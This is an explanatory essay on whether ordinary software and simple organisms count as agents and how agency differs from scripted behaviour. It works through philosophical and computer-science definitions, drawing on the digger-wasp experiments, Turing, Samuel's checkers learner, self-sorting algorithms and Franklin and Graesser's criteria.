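# Whether ordinary software and simple organisms can be agents, and how agency differs from scripted behaviour

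## What is the difference between following a script and acting on one's own wants?

An agent is a system that acts, as opposed to one in which things merely happen. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about how much a system must do to count as an agent. A payroll program and a hungry fox are near opposite ends of the range. An operator or the computer's clock starts the program at the end of the month. It reads hours and pay rates, multiplies them, subtracts tax, prints the payslips and stops. The fox leaves its den without anyone starting it, tries the field where it caught voles last week, finds a way round a new fence, and gives up on that field when it finds nothing. Most people would say that the program follows a script and the fox acts on its own wants. A script is a set of instructions or response rules, fixed in advance, that determines what a system does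 in each situation it distinguishes.

This difference is hard to define. The program and the fox are both physical systems, and everything they do has physical causes. If having causes meant that the program was not an agent, the fox would not be one either. Philosophers constantly ask whether free will is compatible with determinism (the view that earlier states of the world fix all later ones), but an essay on animal agency in The Philosophers' Magazine recommends first asking whether even the simpler powers of animals are compatible with it. The answer might be no. Most accounts of agency leave that question open and look for what distinguishes agents from other things that also have causes.

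Everyday verbs are a poor guide to agency, because they apply to nearly anything. When a fire burns a log, the fire is active and the log is passive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry points out that nest-building ants and a cat hunting a bird are active in a further sense, which does not apply to the fire. A long tradition draws a second distinction, between what animals do and what people do intentionally, such as protesting against an injustice or knitting a sweater. Simple organisms and ordinary software raise difficulties mainly for the first distinction, which falls somewhere between the fire and the ants.

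### Seven test cases

Seven cases serve as tests for every criterion that follows.

- A payroll program turns records of hours into payslips by fixed arithmetic, when someone calls it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, used it as their example of a program that is no agent.
- A thermostat switches a heater on and off to hold a room near a chosen temperature.
- A chess program with hand-written rules looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one that scores highest on a formula its programmers devised. People wrote every rule in it, and it may still beat them.
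- A program that learns by reinforcement begins with no useful rules for its task. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) in return, and adjusts itself so that the actions that brought more reward become more frequent.
- A digger wasp paralyses an insect, drags it to a burrow and leaves it there as food for her young. The routine looks like foresight, at least until an experimenter interferes with it.
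- *Paramecium* is a single-celled pond organism that swims by beating a coat of tiny hairs. When it bumps into something it backs up, turns and sets off in a new direction, all without a nervous system.
- *E. coli* is a gut bacterium, about two thousandths of a millimetre long, that makes its way towards nutrients. Biologists call such movement, toward or away from a chemical, chemotaxis.

The payroll and chess programs are conventional software: people wrote their rules, and neither data nor reward shaped them.

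The thermostat is the standard borderline case, and it is simple enough to describe completely. Someone turns a dial to a temperature, say 20 degrees, which engineers call the set point. A sensor then measures the air temperature. In many older models the sensor is a strip of two bonded metals. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends as the temperature changes, which opens or closes an electrical contact. When the room cools to perhaps 19.5 degrees, the contact closes and the heater comes on. When the room warms to 20.5 degrees, the contact opens and the heater goes off. Without a gap between the two temperatures, the heater would flicker on and off. Engineers call this process negative feedback, because any departure from the set point produces a change that shrinks it.

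Behaviour is usually called goal-directed if it tends to reach the same outcome from different starting points and after disturbances. The behaviour of a thermostat set to 20 degrees fits this description. If the heater is strong enough, the room ends up near 20 degrees whether the house starts out freezing or mild, and the heater runs for longer if someone opens a window. But the thermostat only follows a script of two rules, and the temperature matters to the person who chose it rather than to the thermostat. Many people therefore find a definition of agency that includes thermostats too broad, but a definition that excludes them has to require something other than goal-directed behaviour.

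### Two senses and four concepts

Part of the confusion about software arises because "agent" can mean something that acts, like a fox, or something that acts on another's behalf, like an estate agent. A person has to be able to act in order to represent someone, but software is easily called an agent just because it serves its owner. In *What's an Agent, Anyway?*, Foner describes a Macintosh program called At Your Service, which was advertised as "Phil, your Personal Assistant" with the promise that "he works for you!" Phil spoke a greeting when the computer came on, issued reminders and announced new email. The program worked for its owner in roughly the way a dishwasher does, and Foner judged it pretty trivial.

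A program that follows a script has at most a derived goal, one it has only because someone built it for that purpose or describes it that way. Independent agency, which means acting on goals that belong to the system itself, is a harder question.

Even in the first sense, "agent" means different things in different fields. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes four concepts. The weakest, minimal agency, requires only that a system do something rather than have something done to it. In an example Okasha borrows from Fred Dretske, a captive rat moves its paw towards a lever to get food, or a scientist moves the paw. The immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat in the first case and outside it in the second. By this test, bacteria act when they swim and hearts act when they beat. A species does not act when it goes extinct, because extinction happens to it when its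 last member dies. Many machines pass the test, and it is hard to see how it could exclude a running payroll program.

The concept of an intelligent agent comes from artificial intelligence research and covers anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response, such as a thermostat. The simplest kind, the reflex agent, uses a list of if-then rules to respond only to what it senses at the moment, so a system can follow a script and still be an agent in this sense. More elaborate agents learn, pursue a goal or plan ahead. Virtually all organisms are intelligent agents by this definition, including a plant that grows towards the light, and so are many things inside organisms, such as the immune system.

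Economists use a third concept, the rational agent, whose choices maximise its utility. They mean this to describe its choices, not its thoughts. Suppose an animal chooses between every pair of options and its choices are transitive, meaning that if it takes A over B and B over C, it also takes A over C. Then one can assign each option a number so that the animal always takes the option with the higher number, and it behaves as if it were maximising that number. Researchers have tested rats, pigeons and insects for such consistency. A chess program that always picks the highest-scoring move passes almost trivially, at least while its scores stay fixed, because a ranking by numbers is transitive.

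The most demanding concept is the intentional agent of mainstream philosophy, whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in a suitable way. For example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Philosophers dispute how many animals act in this way, but Okasha thinks they agree that a bacterium swimming towards oxygen does not, because it has no belief about where the oxygen is and the correct explanation of its movement is not psychological.

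Much of the disagreement about whether bacteria are agents comes from two groups using the word for different concepts, and they could agree on every fact about the organism. Of the four concepts, a biologist who calls *E. coli* an agent usually has something like the second in mind, while a philosopher who finds this absurd has the fourth in mind. Stankozi (2023), in *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, traces the disagreement to people's starting points. Those who start from human action, where a conscious intention to smile moves the muscles of the face, set a high standard for agency. Others start from living things in general and compare *E. coli* with a copper statue turning green. They are struck that when food runs out, the bacterium moves off in search of more. Stankozi compares this to the way any child seems immature next to an adult and rather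 capable next to an infant. She recommends going back and forth between the two comparisons and treating agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions.

Some biologists hold that organisms really are agents, while others hold only that treating them as if they were helps explain why evolution shaped their behaviour as it did. For example, a biologist can say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it, without supposing that she reasons at all.

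The dispute is only partly verbal, though. Okasha concludes that none of his four concepts captures what the first group of biologists are trying to describe. The concept of an intelligent agent comes closest, but it includes thermostats and immune systems, and it leaves out autonomy, which intuitively sets organisms apart from other flexible, goal-directed systems. The remaining substantive question is whether a bacterium has something that a thermostat lacks and that falls well short of belief and desire.

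### Movement that a creature guides

Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) is the classic attempt to describe action without requiring a sophisticated mind. Frankfurt argues against the theory that a movement is an action because a fitting desire and belief caused it. Donald Davidson, the philosopher most closely associated with that theory, had already described a case that poses a problem for it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack. A fitting desire and belief have caused the movement, but the climber has not let go intentionally, because he has lost control of his hands.

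Frankfurt concluded that one should look at what happens during a movement, not at what precedes it. As *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) describes his view, the question is whether the movement is under the creature's guidance as it occurs. Guidance does not require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

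One definition of purposive behaviour has two conditions. Adjustments must be available that would compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference must not by itself explain the adjustments. A thermostat seems to meet both. An open window explains why the room is cold, but explaining why the heater comes on requires mentioning the thermostat. A payroll program meets them less well. If a clerk enters 400 hours instead of 40, it will print a payslip for 400 unless a programmer foresaw the mistake and wrote a check for it.

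Purposive behaviour is not always action, however. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to compensate, but a mechanism in the body controls this, not the person. Frankfurt reserves "action" for purposive movement that the creature itself guides, and he insists that humans are not the only creatures capable of it. A spider moves its legs when it walks, but not when a boy pulls them about. Frankfurt holds that this is the same contrast as between a person who raises an arm and a person whose arm someone else raises. Whatever explains the contrast therefore cannot depend on faculties that spiders lack. Much human behaviour does not depend on such faculties either. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of a person whose fingers idly work a candy wrapper loose without the person noticing.

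The Daily Ant's *Philosophy Phriday Ant-i-Intellectualism* (2017) accepts the contrast in the spider example but doubts that it explains much. A leg that kicks when a doctor taps the knee also differs from a leg that the doctor lifts, yet few people would count a knee-jerk among the patient's actions. This is a fair objection to the example, but a weaker one to the idea of guidance, because the patient does not stand ready to correct a knee-jerk once it has started.

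Another objection is that Frankfurt picked the wrong animal. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* cites the jumping spider *Portia labiata*, which hunts spitting spiders and plans a detour to approach them from behind and avoid being spat on. An animal that plans may well have intentions, but Frankfurt could then make the same point with a simpler creature, perhaps *Paramecium*.

The main difficulty is saying when a whole creature, rather than a part of it, guides a process. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, observes that the circulatory system, not the individual, transports nutrients, and asks for a principled way to tell the two levels apart. A spider guides her legs when she walks towards prey, but not when they contract because she has touched something toxic. Buehler conjectures that an individual guides a process when a central structure that coordinates the individual's capacities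 controls that process. In primates, he identifies this structure with the executive system that psychologists study, which switches between tasks, holds on to relevant memories and suppresses distractions. In other creatures the structure need not be psychological, so even a single cell could in principle guide its behaviour, though someone would have to show that it has such a structure. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so it has hardly anything to coordinate.

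### What "wanting" runs together

To say that the fox wants food is to make at least three claims, and a system could satisfy one without the others.

Someone who says a fox wants food may be making three claims. The first is that the fox has a goal, in the sense that its behaviour tends towards food and recovers when something gets in the way. A thermostat also has a goal in this sense. The second is that the goal is the fox's own. Nobody set it, and the fox would still have it if no one were watching or had any use for foxes, whereas a person set the thermostat to 20 degrees. The third is that the fox is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Hunger is unpleasant for it, and eating is a relief.

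The reinforcement learner shows how easily we can confuse goal-directed behaviour, having a goal of one's own, and having feelings. Once it has learned, its behaviour may well count as goal-directed. Whether the goal is its own is much less clear, since the programmers decided what would earn reward, although they did not write the rules it ended up with. The word "reward" also suggests pleasure, but the description of the program mentions only a number. No designer chose *E. coli*'s food, so the bacterium has a better claim than the thermostat to a goal of its own, whether or not it feels anything. A microbiologist who says that *E. coli* wants sugar may mean only that its behaviour is goal-directed, or also that the goal is its own, but a listener may think she means that it feels hunger.

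## Is behaviour scripted because it is rigid, determined or written in advance?

Someone who calls the payroll program scripted could mean that it is rigid, and carries on with its routine when the routine no longer makes sense. They could also mean that its behaviour is determined, so that the same timesheets always produce the same payslips, or that a programmer wrote down in advance what it would do. All three are true of the payroll program, but something can fit one description and not another. An electronic dice game is unpredictable although a programmer wrote it, and a man who has changed jobs may drive to his old office out of habit although nobody wrote him any rules.

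### The wasp that kept checking her burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of rigid behaviour. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in alone, comes out again and pulls the cricket inside. The visit looks like a sensible inspection. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, in work he published in 1879, waited until a wasp was underground and moved her cricket a few inches away. She came up, fetched the cricket back to the threshold and went down alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same wasp, and she was still doing it when he stopped.

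The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's routine to subroutines in a computer's memory. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in his *Scientific American* column and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical and unknowing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he considered the fear that people are also sphexish, only less obviously, and what that would mean for free will.

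Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports and found that the results had been mixed from the start. Fabre tried a second colony some distance from the first. There a wasp fell for the trick two or three times, then seized the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in another place, Fabre found wasps that fell for the trick every time. He decided, without explaining why, that these wasps were the rule.

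The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on a related wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, the wasp took the prey straight in on the fifth occasion, and on the next day she did so after they had moved it four times. On the last day, she went in alone seven times before changing her routine. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book from 1931, describes this wasp immediately after Fabre's, but Wooldridge didn't mention her. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

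Later researchers found more variation. Gerard Baerends got a caterpillar-hunting wasp to repeat the visit up to twenty times before she stopped. Walter Teschner got only three or four repetitions from a closely related species. In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions, between two and eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

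The repetition may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they come out head first and can grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp has to learn to turn round somewhere else. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position each time was an adaptation, because prey easily gets stuck if a wasp pulls it in the wrong way.

This record refutes the claim that a *Sphex* will always repeat herself as long as someone keeps moving her cricket. It doesn't show that wasps learn especially quickly. Twelve of Brockmann's 31 never varied, and the Peckhams' wasp took longer to change her routine on the last day than on the first. But the test covers only a few seconds of a complicated life. Baerends found that the wasps he studied look after several nests at once. A wasp inspects each nest, and what she finds there determines how many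 caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and even the next.

Even if every wasp had repeated the visit forty times, that would not have shown that the wasp was not an agent, just as driving to the wrong office does not show that the man is not one. It would have shown that the outcome was not guiding her movements at this one step, but she could still have been guiding much of the rest. Flexibility does not prove that behaviour is unscripted either. A programmer could write a simulated wasp that counts its inspections and skips the next one after the fourth. Its behaviour would match that of the Peckhams' wasp on the first two days, yet every step would be scripted.

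Keijzer suggests that the story persuades people anyway because Fabre's trick puts the wasp under the experimenter's control. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, moving shapes that normally looked alive stopped looking alive when the viewer had similar control and could start the display at will. If this is right, people stop seeing the wasp as an agent because the experimenter controls it, and they would be wrong to treat that impression as a discovery about the wasp.

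### Determinism and random numbers

Neither physical causes nor determinism distinguishes the payroll program from the fox. If the laws of physics are deterministic, they determine what both do. If they are not, chance also affects the chips that run the payroll program, although engineers work hard to stop it from altering the results.

Even if what matters is behaviour and not physics, repeatability doesn't separate all programs from animals. The payroll program produces the same payslips when it is run twice on the same data, whereas the fox does something different every night. But the fox remembers last night, so she is never in the same state twice. A deterministic program that keeps a growing record of its past can also behave differently when it receives the same input again.

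In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing considered the related argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every circumstance. Turing (1950) replied that this confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A person can know and act on a rule of conduct, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to the body, and his example is that if you pinch a man he will squeak. People clearly lack a complete set of rules of conduct, but a complete set of laws could still govern what they do.

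Watching alone could not establish that there are no such laws, either. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. An outsider could not predict the replies even though the program was completely determined.

Turing's distinction is useful for scripts too, because being determined is different from having a script. A physical law determines how a stone falls, but the stone has no instructions to follow. The payroll program does have instructions, stored in the computer's memory, and the processor carries them out one after another.

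Adding a random number generator to a program does not make it an agent. If a programmer changes the payroll program to print payslips in random order, it will behave differently every month but be no more able to notice or correct a wrong payslip. Most random number generators are deterministic anyway: a formula turns a starting number into a long, irregular-looking sequence, and the same starting number gives the same sequence again. The programmer could replace the formula with a device that measures electrical noise, so that nothing in the program fixed the order. Nobody in the office could tell, and it would be very odd if the replacement had turned the program into an agent. Frankfurt's idea of guidance explains why. If chance moves a creature's leg, the creature is no more guiding the movement than if a boy moves it.

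Randomness can be useful to a system that already has a way to tell good results from bad. Turing gives the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or try numbers at random until one fits. (81 does, because 8 and 1 make 9.) The random method works only because the searcher checks each number and stops at one that fits. It needs no record of what has been tried, and it cannot get held up in a long stretch without solutions. Turing recommended a random element in learning machines for these reasons, and he pointed out that evolution has one too.

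### Can a program do more than its author wrote?

The best-known statement of the idea that programs only do what someone wrote in advance comes from Ada Lovelace. In a memoir of 1842, she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The same view was common once computers existed. Burck (1964) wrote in *Fortune*, in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program that people feed into it.

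One of Turing's replies to Lovelace was that her view reflected the evidence available to her, and that the Engine may have been capable of more than she knew. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned. He answered the variant that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught.

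Turing's most famous reply is that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he had hurried his calculations of what they would do and made mistakes. This reply is weak on its own, because someone who adds up a column of figures carelessly may be surprised by the correct total, even though the adding machine that prints it has originated nothing. Turing expected critics to object in roughly this way. His better point is that they wrongly assumed that a person who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can write every rule of a chess program and have no idea how it will play on the thirtieth move.

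Turing also proposed machines that learn. Instead of writing a program to imitate an adult mind, he suggested writing one to imitate a child's and then educating it, partly with signals that act as rewards and punishments. This seems paradoxical, because learning would have to change the machine's rules, and those rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. Turing answered that the rules that change are less ambitious ones, which hold only for a time. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States, which can stay the same for decades while the laws made under it change. The author of a learning machine writes its permanent rules, but the rules that determine what it does on a given day may be ones that nobody wrote. Turing expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

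Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built such a program for draughts (checkers). Like the hand-written chess program, it looked ahead and scored positions, on the assumption that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a sum of measured features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. He reported that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote it.

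One of his methods was to have the program play against a copy of itself. One side, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move and replaced features that seemed useless. The other side, Beta, kept the same formula for the whole game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's formula to Beta. After Alpha had lost about three times, the program drastically changed Alpha's formula, in case small adjustments could no longer improve it.

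This case is interesting because Samuel did not write the weights his program ended up with, not because it played better than he did. A chess program with hand-written rules can also outplay its author, just by examining far more positions than a person can. A defender of Lovelace can correctly say that Samuel ordered his program to find good weights, and it did. But that changes the objection, because Lovelace's machine does what we know how to order it to do, and Samuel did not know which weights to order.

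Samuel did fix one thing that learning could not change: the program always treated having more pieces than its opponent as an advantage. He described the sign of the term for this advantage, plus or minus, as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" draughts, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that.

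### Sorting without a controller

Even a program that doesn't learn can do things that nobody wrote into it, according to an experiment on sorting algorithms, the familiar programs that put a list of numbers in order. Normally one central procedure moves the numbers. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) let the numbers sort themselves instead, as a simple model of how the cells of an embryo, or of a tadpole with a scrambled face, get into the right places.

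Each element of the list ran its own copy of one of three algorithms. In the bubble version, an element compares itself with its neighbours and swaps with one if the two are in the wrong order. In the insertion version, an element can read the values of all the elements to its left, and it moves left past a larger neighbour once those elements are in order. In the selection version, an element has a target position, at first the far left, and swaps with the element there if that element is larger. Otherwise its target moves one place to the right. All three versions sorted lists of 100 numbers. Counting both comparisons and swaps, the bubble and insertion versions needed fewer steps than their centrally controlled originals, while the selection version needed slightly more.

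The team then froze some of the elements. A movable frozen element never starts a swap, but others can still swap with it, while an immovable one stays where it is. No element's rules mention frozen elements or check whether a swap has worked. Even so, the self-sorting lists ended up with fewer errors than the centrally sorted ones. An error here means an element that is smaller than the one before it. The averages over 100 runs were:

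| Version and type of frozen element | 1 frozen | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The sorting rules account for several of these figures, even though the behaviour sounds resourceful. Bubble elements swap only with their neighbours, so they cannot cross a frozen element, and the two sides sort themselves separately. The frozen element then nearly always has a larger element just before it and a smaller one just after it, which makes two errors. If it is at a random place in a list of 100, the average is about 1.9 errors. Selection elements can swap over a distance, so they sort themselves around the frozen element and leave only one element out of place, which makes one error.

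Zhang and colleagues most emphasise what they call delayed gratification, the ability to move temporarily away from a goal in order to get closer to it later. They measured order by the percentage of elements that are larger than the one before. This percentage sometimes fell before rising further, and they compared the size of each fall with the recovery after it. In the bubble version, the recovery exceeded the fall by 24 per cent on average with no frozen elements, and by 37 per cent with three. In the insertion version, the excess rose from 110 to 119 per cent. The selection version showed no clear trend. The team concluded that the bubble and insertion versions backtrack more when there are more obstacles, and so do not backtrack at random. But their index measures the size of recoveries relative to falls, so a higher value does not by itself mean more backtracking.

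A more basic problem is that whether a list appears to move away from its goal depends on how sorting is measured. The team's measure counts the numbers that are not smaller than the one before them, and always counts the first as in order. By this measure, the list 3, 4, 1, 2 is 75 per cent sorted, because only the 1 is out of order. If a bubble element then swaps the 4 and the 1, the list becomes 3, 1, 4, 2, which is only 50 per cent sorted, so it seems to have gone backwards. Another measure counts all the pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, and the same swap reduces that count from four to three. Every swap in the bubble and insertion versions, with or without frozen elements, corrects exactly one pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. By this second measure, neither version ever moves away from its goal, so neither shows delayed gratification.

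In lists where half the elements followed one algorithm and half another, elements with the same algorithm tended to gather together during the sort, although no element could detect which algorithm it or its neighbour was following. The share of neighbours with the same algorithm began at about 0.5 and, in mixtures of bubble and selection, peaked at 0.72 before sorting pulled the groups apart again. Part of that rise is chance. In a control where elements had different labels but the same algorithm, the peak was still 0.65. For bubble with insertion, the peaks were 0.65 in the real mixture and 0.61 in the control, and for selection with insertion they were 0.69 and 0.57. The effect is statistically significant, but it is much smaller than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

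The clustering also has an ordinary explanation, which the team found could account for it. A selection list needs about 1,100 swaps to sort itself, while a bubble or insertion list needs nearly 2,500. Selection elements therefore reach their part of the list sooner and end up next to each other there. When the team used only the numbers 1 to 10, with ten copies of each, sorting no longer had to break up the groups. The clustering then lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection elements, but not in the mixture of bubble and insertion, which work at about the same speed.

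Zhang and colleagues accept that there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules, but they see the beginnings of minimal agency because the lists have competencies that nobody wrote into them and that are very hard to predict from the code. They also suggest that the clustering aims at a particular level, since it levels off at around 0.7. But a quantity can level off without anything aiming at that level. To find out, one would have to break up the clusters and see whether they formed again for any reason other than the difference in speed, and the team did not report such a test.

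The deflationary reading, that these are unforeseen consequences of simple rules, fits the results better. A traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Nobody plans this, and predicting it takes some mathematics, but few people would call the jam an agent. The experiment still counts against Lovelace. If a sorting algorithm that students have written for decades can do things its programmers never thought of, then writing a program's rules does not amount to scripting everything it does.

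### Rules that results can change

The remaining sense in which behaviour can be scripted is that its rules are fixed. A payroll program that has underpaid everyone for a year will underpay them again next month unless a programmer changes it. When Samuel's program lost with one set of weights, it switched to another. This difference does not depend on whether either program is deterministic or whether anyone is surprised by what it does. It is a difference of degree, because Samuel's program could not change its procedure for adjusting the weights, just as a wasp presumably does not choose how she learns.

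By this standard the thermostat and the hand-written chess program are as scripted as the payroll program, and a program that learns by reinforcement is not. The digger wasp is harder to classify. A wasp that stops inspecting on the fifth occasion may have changed her routine because it was not working, or she may have inherited a routine with a built-in limit, like the simulated wasp that counts to four. A limit is less able to explain the behaviour of a wasp Teschner saw on a steep slope, which lost her caterpillar six times as she turned to grab it. On the seventh attempt she took it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the entrance and held it there with her legs while she turned round.

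If a bacterium inherits all its rules for responding to its surroundings, then natural selection shaped those rules over many generations, and nothing that happens to an individual bacterium will change them. By this standard, *E. coli* would be more scripted than a draughts program, which is awkward because the bacterium has the better claim to a goal of its own.

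## When does computer science count a program as an agent?

By the mid-1990s, researchers and companies were calling many kinds of software "agents", and people kept asking how these differed from ordinary programs. The best-known definition came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which almost 200 colleges and universities were using in 1995. It defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, such as wheels or a robot arm. The definition has barely changed since. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) gives both the 1995 and 2020 wordings, and the main difference is that "effectors" became "actuators".

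A robot with a camera and wheels fits this definition, but so does the payroll program, if reading timesheets counts as sensing and printing payslips counts as acting. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that every program is an agent under this definition if we treat whatever supplies its input and receives its output as its environment.

Russell and Norvig meant the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. An engineer can usefully ask what a payroll program senses and does without deciding whether it is an agent. They used "autonomy" for something closer to the contrast between following a script and wanting something. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes a later edition of their textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its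 designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. By this standard the thermostat has little or no autonomy, while Samuel's draughts program has some, because it learned its weights by playing.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from other programs. They compared ten existing definitions and suspected that each author had based theirs on particular examples. Researchers at Apple required an agent to persist, which excludes a subroutine that runs briefly and stops. Another definition required action in the real world, which excludes all software. IBM required "some degree of independence or autonomy", and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day each month would have enough.

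Their own definition of an autonomous agent has five parts:

- **It is part of an environment.** A system can be an agent in one environment and not in another. A robot that has only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.
- **It senses that environment and acts on it.** Nobody else has to feed it input, or interpret and use its output.
- **It does so over time.** It keeps running, usually until it stops itself.
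- **It pursues its own agenda.** This may consist of drives that evolved or of goals that someone else designed into it.
- **Its actions affect what it senses later.** A robot that moves forward, for example, sees something new.

Franklin and Graesser do not count a payroll program as an agent, because its payslips do not normally change the timesheets it will read next month. It also runs only once and then stops until someone calls it again. They think that one or both of these reasons rule out most ordinary programs.

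A program's purpose makes no difference to whether it counts as an agent. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished letter is not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. A spell checker with the same dictionary and rules might well count as one if it corrected mistakes as the writer typed, because it would keep running and the text it read next would include its own corrections.

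A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because its heater changes the temperature the thermostat later measures. A bacterium also counts. They call the thermostat's control structure absurdly simple, but accept the result as a risk of proposing any definition.

The table below adds the other test cases and two common background programs. Franklin and Graesser judged the payroll program, the spell checkers, the thermostat and the bacterium. The other verdicts come from applying their definition.

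| System | Do its actions affect what it senses later? | Does it keep running? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Not normally | No | No |
| Spell checker run on demand | Not normally | No | No |
| Spell checker that watches the typing | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *E. coli* and *Paramecium* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digger wasp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
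| Hand-written chess program | Yes, through its opponent's replies | Until the game ends | Probably, during a game |
| Program that learns by reinforcement | Yes | While it is learning or acting | Yes |
| Nightly backup job | Yes, if it copies only new changes | No | No |
| Disk monitor that deletes temporary files | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The operating system starts the backup job at two every morning. The job copies any files that have changed since the last backup to another disk, then stops. What it copies one night determines what it finds to copy the next, so it fails Franklin and Graesser's test for agency only because it does not run continuously. A programmer could make it pass by rewriting it as a process that keeps running and waits for two o'clock, even though it would copy the same files at the same times. Franklin and Graesser's example of a software agent, Sumpy, looks after a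 file system, and one part of it backs up files. They count that part as an agent in its own right because it runs continuously and affects what it senses next.

The disk monitor checks a disk every minute and deletes temporary files when the disk is more than 90 per cent full. It is in effect a thermostat for disk space. A monitor that only emails an administrator a warning is harder to classify, because space is freed only if the administrator reads the email and acts on it, and an agent is not supposed to need anyone else to use its output.

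The payroll program needs only slightly more change than the backup job to come close to meeting Franklin and Graesser's whole definition of an agent. Many payroll programs already store each employee's earnings and tax for the year so far and read the totals back next month, so some of their output becomes input. A programmer would also have to leave the program running and have it check the date, but its arithmetic would stay the same. Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail in borderline cases, but this is a larger problem, because a programmer can turn almost any scheduled program into one that keeps running. Whether a program runs continuously depends on how someone set it up and has little to do with whether it has goals of its own.

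### Agents that follow scripts

Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent pursue its own agenda looks more promising, but they include goals that others designed in, so the disk monitor's goal of keeping space free is enough.

Franklin and Graesser take the idea to an extreme with an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells him. They hold that he acts autonomously when he consults George and then obeys, because his own drive moves him to do both, although they place him on the fuzzy boundary of their definition and call him quite useless. Many computers run a similar program, the command interpreter, which waits for a typed instruction, carries it out and waits for the next. If obeying can be a system's own agenda, then requiring an agent to have its own agenda excludes very little.

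Franklin and Graesser also list nine properties that agents may have. By their definition, all agents are reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. The other five properties, which include learning and being flexible ("actions are not scripted"), are optional, so an agent can follow a script from beginning to end. Their definition separates agents from programs that run once and stop, which is a different contrast from the one between the payroll program and the fox.

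The list also conflicts with their verdict that a thermostat is an agent. They explain "goal-oriented" as not simply acting in response to the environment, but a thermostat only responds to the temperature. Either a thermostat is not an agent, or being goal-oriented requires less than they say.

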